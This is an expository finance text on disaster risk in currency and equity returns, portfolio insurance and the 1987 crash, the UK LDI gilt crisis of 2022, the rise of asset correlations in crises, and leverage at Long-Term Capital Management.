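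Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh published a less favourable test in 2012. They gave the bad years in the historical record more weight than their actual share, rather than assuming a hypothetical disaster, and checked whether the standard model then fitted. It still needed very high risk aversion. They also found that if disasters were frequent enough to explain the premium with low risk aversion, the historical record would very probably have contained more of them. Giving bad years more weight also made the model worse at explaining why some shares earn more than others, since nearly all shares fall together in such years. Reweighting can't account for a disaster worse than any on record. But it is hard to explain the differences between shares by assuming such a disaster, since it would presumably hit all shares too.

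Currencies offer more chances to test the idea because there are many of them and most have traded options. Farhi and Gabaix use the risk reversal, which is the gap in implied volatility between a put and a matching call (a right to buy). It is large when traders fear a sudden fall in the currency. If disaster risk drives exchange rates, currencies with large risk reversals should have high interest rates and high average returns, and a currency should fall on the day its risk reversal rises. The risk reversals of the riskiest currencies should also rise when carry trades in general lose money. All four predictions broadly match the data, but the third is a weaker test because almost any theory predicts that a currency will fall when traders become more worried about it.

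Economists have had less success separating a peso problem from rival explanations. *Peso Problems and Heterogeneous Trading* examined currency returns but could not establish whether they came from a peso problem, the changing influence of traders who expect exchange rates to return to earlier levels, or both.

A sharper test uses options to remove disaster risk from the trade. A carry trader who buys puts on the high-interest currency gives up some income to cap the possible loss. If the hedged trade still earns most of the original profit, fear of a crash cannot have been the main reason for that profit. Farhi and Gabaix describe the results as disputed. Jakub Jurek, using this method, attributes at most a third of carry-trade returns to disaster risk. Farhi and other colleagues, using options at several strike prices, estimate that disaster risk accounts for a large fraction of the carry-trade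 premium in advanced countries from 1996 to 2014.

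## Portfolio insurance, the 1987 crash and the assumption that one can always trade

An investor who buys a put option on his shares knows the most he can lose. In the 1980s a large American pension fund could not easily buy one, because exchange-traded options came only in standard strike prices and short maturities, and the SEC limited how many one investor could hold (Jacobs, 1997, *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*). Portfolio insurance imitated a put by trading, and it worked only if the fund could always sell at close to the last price.

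### Imitating a put option

The theory behind portfolio insurance came from a 1973 paper by the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes. They showed that a mix of shares and cash, adjusted as the share price moves, can produce the same payoff as an option.

Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth either 110 or 90 at the end of the period, and cash earns no interest. A put with a strike price of 100 pays nothing if the share rises and 10 if it falls, so an investor with the share and the put ends up with 110 or 100. Half a share and 55 in cash give the same result, since 55 + 55 is 110 and 45 + 55 is 100. That mix costs 105, so the put must be worth 5.

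Black and Scholes let the price move continuously, so the investor must also adjust the mix continuously. With no interest, an investor who wants at least K for each share in T years holds N(d) of a share and keeps the rest in cash, where

d = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] ÷ (σ√T).

S is the current price, σ is the annual volatility, and N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below d. For a floor of 95 in one year and a volatility of 15%, the investor holds 66% of a share when the price is 100. If the price quickly falls to 90, the holding drops to 39% of a share. The investor therefore sells two-fifths of the holding during a 10% fall and buys it back if the price recovers.

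The insurance costs money because the fund sells low and buys back high. This cost should average about 3.7 per share over the year at a volatility of 15%, and about 9.3 at 30%. A fund that assumed 15% based on a calm year would therefore fall short of its target by an average of 5.6 per share if volatility doubled. Rendleman and O'Brien (1990), in *The Effects of Volatility Misestimation on Option-Replication Portfolio Insurance*, say that the outcome depends critically on estimating volatility correctly.

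Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, turned the theory into a business. They founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein (LOR) in 1981 with John O'Brien, their marketing partner (Bookstaber, 2017, *This Is the End*). The firm's computers calculated how much of a client's money should be in shares at each level of the market. Insurers usually sold stock-index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the index falls, rather than the client's shares. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, explains that futures were cheaper to trade and that many insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares.

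The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash and estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of assets, after growing more than fourfold during 1987. Leland's obituary *Mark Rubinstein*, published by the University of California Academic Senate, gives an estimate of $100 billion by the middle of that year. Pension managers who bought insurance typically also bought more shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

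### The constant-proportion version

A simpler form of portfolio insurance needs no option formula. The fund chooses a floor and calls the difference between its assets and the floor the cushion. It then holds a fixed multiple of the cushion in shares:

shares = multiplier × (assets − floor).

With assets of 100, a floor of 90 and a multiplier of 5, the cushion is 10 and the fund holds 50 in shares and 50 in cash. If shares fall 4%, the fund loses 2. The cushion is now 8, so the fund should hold 40 in shares. It still has 48, so it sells 8.

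Each further 4% fall reduces the cushion by a fifth, so after n falls it is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which never reaches zero. Ten such falls take the market down 33.5%, but the fund still has 91.1. If the market falls 33.5% before the fund can trade, the fund loses 16.8 and ends up with 83.2.

In general, the fund breaches its floor if shares fall between trades by more than 1 divided by the multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, the limit is 20%. A fall of 22% would cost the fund 11 and leave it with 89.

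Before October 1987, 20% looked very safe. The Dow Jones index's largest one-day fall since the early 1920s was 12.8%, in October 1929, and even a fund with a multiplier of 7 would have survived it. A fund that calibrated its multiplier on 60 years of daily prices, including the 1929 crash, would still have chosen one too high for a sudden fall as large as the one in 1987.

### 14 to 20 October 1987

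The decline began on Wednesday 14 October with news of a larger trade deficit than investors expected and a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, takeover stocks fell, and portfolio insurers began to sell. The table combines the task force's figures for the insurers' futures sales with the change in the Dow. The shares of volume exclude trades by the futures exchange's own market makers and trades the task force could not attribute to anyone.

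| October 1987 | Insurers' futures sales | Share of futures volume | Change in the Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | $0.5 billion | 14% | -3.8% |
| Thursday 15 | $1.0 billion | 19% | -2.4% |
| Friday 16 | $2.1 billion | 26% | -4.6% |
| Monday 19 | $4.0 billion | 43% | -22.6% |
| Tuesday 20 | $2.8 billion | 38% | +5.9% |

By Friday evening the insurers had sold less than their formulas required. A typical formula required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, or at least $12 billion on $60 billion of insured assets. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Hedge funds and other traders could work out that more sales were due, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

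On Monday portfolio insurers sold almost $400 million of futures in the first half hour. The fall in futures prices spread to shares through index arbitrage. When futures are cheaper than the shares in the index, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the shares, which pulls the two prices together. One large portfolio insurance client also began selling shares directly, in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. After about 2 p.m. many arbitrageurs stopped trading because the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system could not keep up. With fewer arbitrageurs buying futures, the futures price fell to 20 index points below the value of the shares. The S&P 500 futures contract ended the day down 29%, while the index itself fell about 20%.

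That gap mattered to portfolio insurers because their calculations assumed that selling futures was equivalent to selling shares. A client selling futures on Monday afternoon had to accept much less than the index implied or go without protection.

Before the opening on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply liquidity, and both markets rose sharply. Heavy selling then resumed, and futures fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, at times trading as much as 40 points below the index. At their lowest, they implied a Dow near 1,400, when the actual Dow was just above 1,700. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15. Later that afternoon, a series of companies announced share buybacks, and the market recovered.

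Monday's losses also reduced the money available for buying. Futures traders must add to their deposits, called margin, when they lose money. Carlson reports that margin calls were about ten times their usual size and the clearing house collected from the losers well before it paid the winners. Firms had to borrow from banks already worried about lending to them. The Federal Reserve encouraged the banks to keep lending, and without that credit some firms could not have met their margin calls.

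### How the insurers' sales moved the price

The portfolio insurance formula, like VaR, assumes that its user's trades do not affect the market price. When the insured funds are large enough to move the market, their sales lower the price, and the formula requires them to sell more.

A simple calculation shows how the effect grows. Suppose outside news would lower the market by e. Let k be the further fall caused by the sales that insurers make in response to a 1% fall, also in per cent. The total fall d must satisfy

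d = e + kd, so d = e ÷ (1 − k).

At the task force's ratio, $60 billion of insured assets produces about $1.2 billion of sales for each 1% fall. If, for illustration, every $1 billion of sales lowers the market by 0.4%, each 1% fall causes a further fall of 0.48%. Then k is 0.48, and news that justifies a 10% fall produces a 19% fall. With 50% more insured assets, or $90 billion, k is 0.72 and the fall nearly doubles to 36%. As k approaches 1, the market has no stable price until the insurers run out of shares to sell or other investors step in.

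*A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability* (Tepper and Borowiecki, 2014) derives a similar threshold for investors who buy with borrowed money. The threshold depends on these investors' size and leverage and on how readily others buy when prices fall. Past returns do not show how close the market is to this threshold, as was also the case with the crowded share funds of August 2007.

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create and amplify through their own reactions. They contrast it with exogenous risk, such as the weather, which people's reactions don't change. Their best-known example is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made them walk in time with the sway and increased it. An engineer who assumed that a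 thousand people step at random would have calculated almost no chance of them walking in step.

Whether $60 billion to $90 billion of insured stock was enough to have such an effect depends on how much each sale moved prices. The $1 trillion loss was about 31% of the market's value, so the market was worth about $3.2 trillion and only 2% to 3% of it was insured. If buyers readily absorb sales that carry no news about companies, as is usually assumed, selling part of the insured stock should barely affect prices. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) instead extrapolated from the price impact of trades in individual shares to the whole market, and found an impact large enough to explain crashes. This is a big extrapolation, because nobody can repeatedly test the effect of selling 1% of the entire stock market.

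### What a real put would have revealed

In August 1987, two months before the crash, Grossman (1987) explained in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* why imitation puts could be more dangerous than real ones. If many investors want to get out before the market falls 25%, the price of a put with that strike rises. Buyers of insurance learn from the high price how expensive their plan is, and some give it up. Other investors learn that it may soon be profitable to keep cash ready for buying shares. An investor who plans to imitate a put does not have to buy anything in advance, so no market price reveals the plan.

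Grossman's model has three dates. On the first, an unknown fraction of investors adopt portfolio insurance, and traders he calls market timers decide how much capital to keep available. On the second, news arrives and the insured investors trade. On the third, the price returns to the value justified by the news. Market timers profit by buying from forced sellers, so they would keep more capital available if they knew the insured fraction was high. Because they don't know the fraction, they keep enough for an average case, and the price falls too far when the fraction is above average.

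Gerard Gennotte and Leland extended the argument in 1990. In their model, other investors partly infer the value of shares from the price. If they don't know that portfolio insurers are selling, they assume the price is falling because someone has bad news, so they lower their own estimates and buy less. Jacobs reports that insured assets worth 5% of the market can then set off a 30% fall, compared with 1% if everyone knows the insurers' plans.

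Five per cent is more than the insured share in 1987, and portfolio insurance was already well known by then. Carlson cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 12 October which warned that it "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Traders who anticipated the insurers' sales sold ahead of them on Friday and Monday, making the fall worse. Knowledge of coming sales stabilises the market when it reaches people with money to buy, but can destabilise it when it reaches traders who can sell first. Gennotte and Leland favoured announcing insurers' trades in advance. Leland had co-founded LOR, which sold portfolio insurance, so he had an interest in treating secrecy as the problem rather than the product, but Grossman reached much the same view without owning such a firm.

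### The dispute over the cause

Rubinstein (1988) defended the product within months of the crash in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*. He put insurers' share of the dollar change in net sold positions on 19 October at perhaps 12% and thought it unlikely that this was substantial. The figure is lower than the 43% in the table mainly because it covers more than the futures market. Insurers sold $1.7 billion of shares in New York and $4 billion of futures, together about 15% of all outside sales in the two markets.

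Neither percentage is enough to determine how much the sales moved prices. Over the four trading days to Monday's close, investors traded only 3% of American shares, while prices fell by almost a third. A seller who must sell at any price can move prices much more than his share of volume suggests, especially if others expect him to keep selling.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange appointed its own inquiry, whose members included the economist Merton Miller and Scholes. Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988), in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, found no statistically reliable relation between price changes over 15-minute intervals and trading by pension funds and broker-dealers in those intervals. They also argued that Monday morning's gap between futures and share prices was an illusion, because many shares had not opened and the published index still used Friday's prices for them.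 They were probably right, since later studies that adjusted for the late openings supported this explanation. Their test of 15-minute intervals is less convincing, because traders who sold before the insurers did would have lowered the price in an earlier interval. Miller and colleagues conceded that fear of further insurance sales may have done as much harm as the sales themselves.

Events around Tuesday's trading halt support a larger role for insurers. With futures trading suspended, most of them could not sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. Miller and colleagues attribute Tuesday's recovery to share buybacks and the Federal Reserve, but the most influential buybacks came after this first rise, and neither explains the fall after the reopening. However, this is only one episode, and it occurred on a day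 of rumours that the exchanges might fail.

The fall was also worldwide. McGraw Hill's *Two mysterious crashes* reproduces some of the economist Richard Roll's figures for October 1987. Measured in dollars, shares fell 21.6% in the United States, 22.1% in Britain and 7.7% in Japan. Miller and colleagues note that many countries without portfolio insurance suffered falls as large as the American one. A market could therefore fall that far without portfolio insurers of its own. But the comparison does not show what the American market would have done without them, since foreign investors watched New York closely and American mutual funds were selling in London on Monday morning. London was already down 10% by midday, before New York opened, but New York had fallen on the three previous trading days.

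Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, looked for the cause in investors' thinking. He surveyed investors right after the crash, and 605 individuals and 284 institutions responded. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had thought or talked about 1929 in the few days before the crash. Only 5.5% of the institutions used portfolio insurance, while about 10% of each group had a stop-loss policy, a plan to sell after a given fall. None of the individuals and only three institutions mentioned the takeover bill that the task force had named as a trigger.

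The 5.5% is a poor guide to the amount of money insured, since a few very large funds did much of the selling. Shiller's more important point is that people sold to cut their losses long before anyone had a formula for it. Some insured funds might have sold anyway. If so, his evidence weakens the case against LOR's product but supports the feedback explanation, which requires only that people sell because prices have fallen. The formula probably made the selling more uniform and persuaded some pension funds to hold more shares in the first place.

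Jacobs, a money manager, blames the insurers most directly. In an interview with Derivatives Strategy (2000), he addressed Leland's objection that markets also crashed in 1929, when there was no portfolio insurance. He replied that investors in 1929 had bought shares with borrowed money, and their lenders forced them to sell when prices fell. He estimates that insurers' forced sales in 1987 were similar in size. This is a good answer because it identifies the same mechanism in both crashes. But Miller and colleagues dispute the history, noting that margin loans in 1929 came to only about 10% of the value of all shares.

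Jacobs and Rubinstein also disagree about whether the insurance worked. Rubinstein writes that most programmes met their minimum returns, although many did worse than expected. Jacobs says that many insurers could not sell in time to stop returns from falling well below the minimum. Both could be right, because the programmes that fell short could be numerous and still a minority. Rubinstein agrees that the crash undermined the low trading costs and gap-free price movements that every programme needed. In *Comments on the Market Crash*, published six months after the crash, Leland and Rubinstein concluded that anyone who blamed it on either a panic or a few large sellers must "strongly reject the standard model".

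Portfolio insurance probably did not start the fall, but it very likely contributed to it on the Monday and Tuesday. How much of the 20% fall it caused is unknown. Insurance by dynamic trading shrank quickly afterwards, and option prices came to include a lasting premium for crash protection.

### UK pension funds in September 2022

The same mechanism appeared again 35 years later in the market for British government bonds, or gilts. Many British company pension schemes have promised to pay fixed pensions for decades. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to meet those payments. Long-dated gilts offset this risk because they gain value when rates fall. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts while also holding shares, so they used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed against gilts or used derivatives to get the same exposure with less money.

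Suppose an LDI fund has £30 million of capital and holds £90 million of long gilts, a leverage of 3. If the gilts' yield rises by one percentage point, their price falls by roughly 20% and the fund loses £18 million. It then has £12 million of capital and £72 million of gilts, so its leverage has doubled to 6. To return to 3 without new capital, it must sell £36 million of gilts, half of what it has left. This is the constant-proportion rule again, with a multiplier of 3 and a floor of zero, but here the lenders' demands for collateral enforce the sales.

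On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% before the announcement to about 5% on 28 September. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that the four-day rise was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds sold gilts to meet collateral demands, which lowered prices and led to further demands. Many funds held the same long-dated bonds, and pension schemes, the usual buyers, were in the same position.

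On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day, and yields fell by about a percentage point that day. By the time it stopped on 14 October, the Bank had spent £19.3 billion of the £65 billion it had made available. The presence of a buyer with unlimited money evidently helped the market more than the purchases alone would have, because funds no longer had to fear each other's sales.

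Most of the pension schemes were not going bankrupt, because higher yields also reduced the amount they needed to hold for future pensions, often by more than they lost on gilts. Many had other assets that could have met the collateral demands, but trustees needed days or weeks to sell them and move the money, while lenders wanted it within hours or days. Schemes that shared a pooled LDI fund were especially slow because the manager had to collect capital from many of them at once.

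LDI funds held spare capital for a rise in yields, but only for a smaller or slower rise than the one that occurred. In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that they be able to withstand a rise of at least about 2.5 percentage points. The fund in the example would lose all its capital after a rise of 1.7 points, so to meet this standard it would have to reduce its leverage from 3 to below 2.

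## Correlations in crises and the failure of diversification

Portfolio insurers tried to limit losses by selling as prices fell. Diversification is an older method, in which investors hold many different assets so that gains on some offset losses on others. How well this works depends on the correlations between the assets, which a risk model estimates from the same calibration window as their volatilities. Measured correlations between risky assets usually rise in a crisis. Part of that rise is a statistical artefact, but this does not reduce investors' losses.

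### The arithmetic of diversification

Suppose a portfolio has weights wᵢ, volatilities σᵢ and correlations ρᵢⱼ. Its variance is

σₚ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ,

where the sums cover every pair of holdings and each holding's correlation with itself is 1. If there are n equal holdings with the same volatility σ, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to

σₚ² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

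The table gives the portfolio's volatility when each holding has a volatility of 20%.

| Correlation | 10 holdings | 100 holdings | Unlimited holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |

With ten holdings, a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the portfolio's volatility, and therefore its VaR under a normal distribution, by 71%, even if no holding becomes more volatile. At the higher correlation, adding more assets of the same kind barely reduces the portfolio's volatility.

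A hedged position becomes riskier when the correlation between its two sides falls. If a fund buys one asset and sells short an equal amount of another with the same volatility σ, the variance of the difference in their returns is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. At a volatility of 20% each, the standard deviation is 12.6% when the correlation is 0.8 and 25.3% when it is 0.2.

### Why measured correlation rises on volatile days

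Risk managers call a jump in correlations during a crisis a "correlation breakdown". Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997) proved in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations* that the obvious test for one, comparing correlations on volatile and quiet days in past data, can indicate a breakdown even when the underlying correlation has not changed.

Let x and y be two normally distributed returns with correlation ρ, and let A be a condition on x alone, such as a move of more than two sigma in either direction. On the days that meet the condition, the correlation is

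ρ_A = ρ ÷ √[ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × Var(x) ÷ Var(x | A)],

where Var(x | A) is the variance of x on those days. If x varies more than usual on the selected days, the correlation is further from zero than ρ. If x varies less than usual, it is closer to zero.

The reason is that y has one part that follows x and another that is independent of x. Selecting days with large moves in x makes the first part larger and leaves the second unchanged, so a larger share of the movement in y comes from x.

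Loretan and English, in *Evaluating “correlation breakdowns” during periods of market volatility*, give an example in which x and another variable have a true correlation of 0.5. They count a day as volatile if x moves more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean, which happens on 5% of days. On those days, the variance of x is about 5.6 times its overall variance, and the calculated correlation is 0.81. On the other 95% of days, the correlation is 0.45.

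Selecting days can also bias the correlation downward. In the same data, the correlation over only the worst tenth of days for x is 0.23, because x varies less within that group than over the whole sample. A correlation from selected days therefore means little unless it is compared with what the same selection would give if the distribution had not changed.

Because of the same effect, a bank that estimates its risk from a quiet quarter will tend to both underestimate volatility and overestimate diversification. Loretan and English simulated 60-day quarters with a true correlation of 0.5. In quarters when the measured variance of one of the two variables was 0.3 to 0.5 times its true value, the median measured correlation was 0.36. When the measured variance was 1.7 to 1.9 times its true value, the median was 0.61.

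Real data often look like these simulations. Boyer and his colleagues studied daily changes in the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998. The overall correlation was 0.50, but it was 0.75 on the 5% of days with the largest moves in the mark and 0.45 on the rest. Both figures were within the range that a normal distribution with a constant correlation would produce. Loretan and English compared British and German share indices over 34 quarters and found only three outside the 90% range for an unchanged distribution, about as many as chance would produce.

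Neither study shows that correlations never change. In the longer paper's currency data, correlations in three of the quarters after the Mexican crisis of December 1994 were too high for volatility to explain. The rise in correlations in autumn 1998 is also harder to attribute to volatility alone than the share indices suggest. Loretan and English cite a study of yield spreads on 26 instruments in ten economies, in which the average correlation rose from 0.11 in the first six months of 1998 to 0.37 in the month after mid-August. For a pair with those two correlations, the formula implies that variance rose 13-fold, making volatility 3.6 times as high, if the underlying relationship stayed the same. A rise that large is possible in a panic, but it would need checking before volatility could be accepted as the explanation.

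### Tests that allow for the bias

Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, used the correction to test whether crises change the links between national stock markets. They compared correlations in a stable period with those just after the American crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Hong Kong market's fall in October 1997. The raw correlations rose significantly in several countries, a pattern economists usually call contagion, but almost none of the increases remained after the correction.

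The correction can be large. If a crisis raises the variance of the first market fivefold, a measured correlation of 0.7 is corrected to 0.4. But the method assumes that shocks run from the first market to the second, that no other shock hits both, and that volatility specific to the second market stays the same. If that volatility rises too, the correction is too large. Forbes and Rigobon's result is good evidence against inferring contagion from raw correlations, but weaker evidence that the links between markets did not change. Their test also doesn't distinguish falls from rallies.

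Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, made that separation using monthly returns for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 1959 to 1996. For each pair of markets that included the United States, they fitted generalised Pareto distributions to the extreme returns and estimated how strongly the two tails were linked. They compared this estimate with the value implied by a normal distribution at the same threshold. Under a normal distribution, the correlation between extreme returns shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, so the bias makes a breakdown harder to find.

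The ordinary correlation between the United States and Britain was 0.52. It was 0.68 beyond a threshold 10 percentage points below the mean and 0.19 beyond one 10 points above it, whereas a normal distribution implies about 0.21 on either side. Correlation therefore rose in large falls but not in large rallies. With thresholds chosen to balance bias against sampling error, the average over the four pairs was 0.51 for falls and 0.12 for rises, and the difference was statistically significant for every pair except the one with Japan. The estimates for falls used only 16 to 25 months per market, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Longin and Solnik note that the result does not depend on October 1987.

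Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric correlations of equity portfolios*, found the same pattern within the United States, using 1,852 weekly returns from July 1963 to December 1998. They grouped shares by industry, size and other characteristics, and measured each group's correlation with the whole market in weeks when both rose or both fell by more than a given amount. When both fell, the correlations were on average 0.116 higher than a normal distribution implies (reported in the paper as 11.6%). When both rose, they could not distinguish the correlations from those implied by a normal distribution. The asymmetry remained when they left out the 1987 crash.

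It was also significant among utilities and oil companies, which investors often buy for protection. It was larger for shares that usually respond little to the market than for those that respond strongly. An investor who chose defensive shares for their low average correlation would have lost some of the benefit of diversification when the market fell.

These findings are compatible with Forbes and Rigobon's. If markets are always more closely linked in large falls than in large rallies, the links need not change when a crisis begins. But a single correlation estimated from all days still understates how closely markets move together in large falls.

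Later data show a wider gap. In *When Diversification Fails*, Page and Panariello (2018) studied American and foreign shares from January 1970 to June 2017. The correlation was 0.87 around the worst 1% of months for American shares and −0.17 around the best 1%. Because 1% of the sample is only about six months, they also gave some weight to less extreme months. They applied the same weights to simulated normally distributed returns for comparison.

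Diversification fails more in some markets than in others. Christoffersen, Errunza and colleagues (2011), in *Is the Potential for International Diversification Disappearing?*, found that correlations rose among both developed and emerging stock markets between 1973 and 2009. Emerging markets were still much less likely than developed ones to share extreme moves, because many of their crises are confined to one country. Because correlations have risen, models that use decades of data to avoid calm-period bias can still underestimate them.

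### Why assets fall together

Some assets share an exposure that matters little in ordinary times. Longin and Solnik mention the oil shock of 1974, which hit all the main stock markets at once, whereas in quieter years each market mostly follows its own economy. Corporate bonds take on more of the risks of shares when prices fall. While a company is healthy, its bondholders receive fixed payments whatever happens to its share price. If it nears default, they may end up owning what is left of it, so the bond begins to behave like a share. Page and Panariello use this argument, from the economist Robert Merton, to explain why corporate bonds and shares became highly correlated in 2008.

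Assets with little in common can also fall together because the same investors own them. Forbes and Rigobon describe a model in which a crisis in one country leaves investors short of cash, so they sell assets in other countries too. This is the same kind of forced selling as in 1987 and August 2007, but spread across markets, and it is again hard to predict from past returns.

Page and two colleagues studied data ending in February 2008 and found that mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from pools of home loans, were among the few assets that seemed to move independently of shares in falling markets. In the last quarter of 2008, these securities fell with everything else. The reported quarterly returns of property funds and private companies can be misleading even when correlations don't change. They are roughly a moving average of the true returns, which hides much of the correlation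 with shares.

Investors who flee risky assets often buy government bonds. This flight to safety raises bond prices while share prices fall, which lowers the correlation between the two, so the rule that all correlations go to 1 in a crisis is wrong. But Page and Panariello found that although bonds cushioned losses when shares fell, shares did not cushion losses when bonds fell.

### Shares and bonds in 2022

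Many investors hold 60% of their money in shares and 40% in bonds, expecting the bonds to gain when shares fall. From 2000 to 2019 they usually did, according to *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (Adrian, Kramer and Malik, International Monetary Fund, 2026). But in 2022 American shares lost about 18% and a broad index of American bonds lost about 13%, so the 60/40 portfolio lost about 16%.

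Inflation probably caused shares and bonds to fall together in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4%. When investors worry mainly about growth, bad news lowers expected profits, which hurts shares, but also lowers expected interest rates, which helps bonds. When they worry mainly about inflation, bad news raises expected interest rates and hurts both. The asset manager BNY explains changes in the sign of the correlation this way. The explanation also fits the inflationary 1970s and 1980s, when shares and bonds mostly moved together.

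The bias that Boyer and his colleagues identified cannot explain this reversal, because in their formula selecting volatile days moves a correlation towards or away from zero but never changes its sign. A risk manager using twenty years of data, including the crisis of 2008, would have estimated a negative correlation, because none of those years had inflation like that of 2022.

The damage depended on how much an investor had relied on bonds to hedge shares. Suppose shares have a volatility of 16% and bonds 6%. When their correlation rises from −0.3 to 0.6, the volatility of a 60/40 portfolio rises from 9.2% to 11.2%. This supports the fund manager AQR's point, in a text carried by Hedge Fund Alpha, that such a portfolio always depended mainly on shares. Some funds borrow to buy more bonds, until the bonds contribute as much risk as the shares, and the negative correlation had made that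 borrowing look safe. For these funds, the same change in correlation raises volatility by 51%.

The level of the stock-bond correlation in 2026 depends on how one measures it. Advisorpedia's *The Diversification Advantage Investors Counted On Is Changing* tracks the correlation of monthly returns over the previous three years, which has been positive since 2022 and peaked at 0.72. Oxford Economics' *Stock bond correlation will become positive again in 2026* reported in October 2025 that the correlation had recently turned negative, presumably over a shorter window, and called this temporary. In December 2025, Koesterich was more hopeful that bonds would become a hedge again in *Bonds Starting to Offer More Diversification*, written for the asset manager BlackRock. In February 2026, Adrian and his colleagues still found that shares and bonds increasingly fell together in sharp selloffs. Bonds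 may well protect investors in a recession with low inflation, but a risk manager cannot assume that the next crisis will be of that kind.

### Choosing a correlation for bad days

Even if part of the rise in correlation is an artefact, it is a mistake for a risk manager to keep the long-run figure and raise only the volatilities. The ten holdings from the start of this section show why. Each has a volatility of 20%, or a variance of 400 in squared percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, a common factor such as the state of the economy can account for 80 of this, and the other 320 is specific to the holding.

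If the variance of the common factor rises fivefold and nothing else changes, each holding's variance becomes 400 + 320, or 720, which is a volatility of 26.8%. The correlation between any two holdings rises to 400/720, or 0.56, although each responds to the common factor as before. The specific risks partly cancel across ten holdings, so the portfolio's variance is 400 + 320/10, or 432, and its volatility is 20.8%. A manager who raised the volatilities to 26.8% but kept the correlation at 0.2 would calculate a portfolio volatility of only 14.2%.

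Loretan and English therefore advise managers to use correlations from past volatile periods when they calculate losses for a volatile scenario. For shares, the evidence from Longin and Solnik and from Ang and Chen suggests using correlations from large falls only, since pooling falls with rallies understates the correlation in falls.

The manager has to move each correlation in the direction that would hurt the portfolio. Setting every correlation to 0.8 would be simpler, but it would make a hedged fund look safer than it is. The changes must also be consistent with one another. For example, three assets cannot all have correlations of −0.6 with each other, because an equal holding of the three would then have a negative variance.

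Correlations taken from past crises may also have the wrong sign. In 2021, a manager who used stressed correlations from the crises of the previous two decades would have assumed that government bonds would rise as shares fell. To prepare for 2022, the manager would have needed a scenario in which inflation made both fall.

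## Leverage and optimisation at Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, relied on the two sides of each trade moving closely together and on different trades moving independently of one another. In August 1998 the correlation within trades fell, the correlation between trades rose, and the fund lost 44% of its capital.

John Meriwether had run the bond arbitrage group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers before he founded LTCM, which began trading in February 1994. His partners included Scholes and Merton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, reports that investors earned 20% in the first ten months, then 43%, 41% and 17% in the next three years.

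### Small price differences and borrowed money

A typical LTCM trade used US Treasury bonds. The newest 30-year bond is easier to trade than the one issued before it, so investors pay slightly more for it, although the US government backs both. In *Arbitrage*, which draws on interviews with LTCM's partners, the sociologist MacKenzie reports that the two bonds' yields seldom differed by much more than 0.1 percentage points in the 1990s. LTCM bought the older, cheaper bond and sold the newer one short. A rise in interest rates lowered both prices, so the gain on the newer bond roughly cancelled the loss on the older one. The fund made money as the newer bond aged and lost its premium.

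The profit on such a trade is small compared with the position. MacKenzie describes one that combined bonds with swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. LTCM made $35 million on a position of $5 billion, or 0.7%. But it committed only $100 million to $125 million of its own capital, so its return was 28% to 35% in eight months or less. At that leverage, a loss of 2% to 2.5% on the position would have used up all of that capital.

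The partners expected to wait out temporary losses, because a trade of this kind must end in profit if the fund can hold it until the bonds mature. But the lenders revalued the collateral daily, so LTCM could wait only as long as it could meet their demands for more collateral.

Some trades depended more directly on markets staying calm. In 1997 LTCM sold large quantities of five-year options on share indices. The prices of options on the S&P 500 implied a volatility of 20% a year or more. The index's actual volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years, so the options looked far too expensive. LTCM hedged the positions with index futures, but these protect the seller only against moves in the index, not against a rise in implied volatility.

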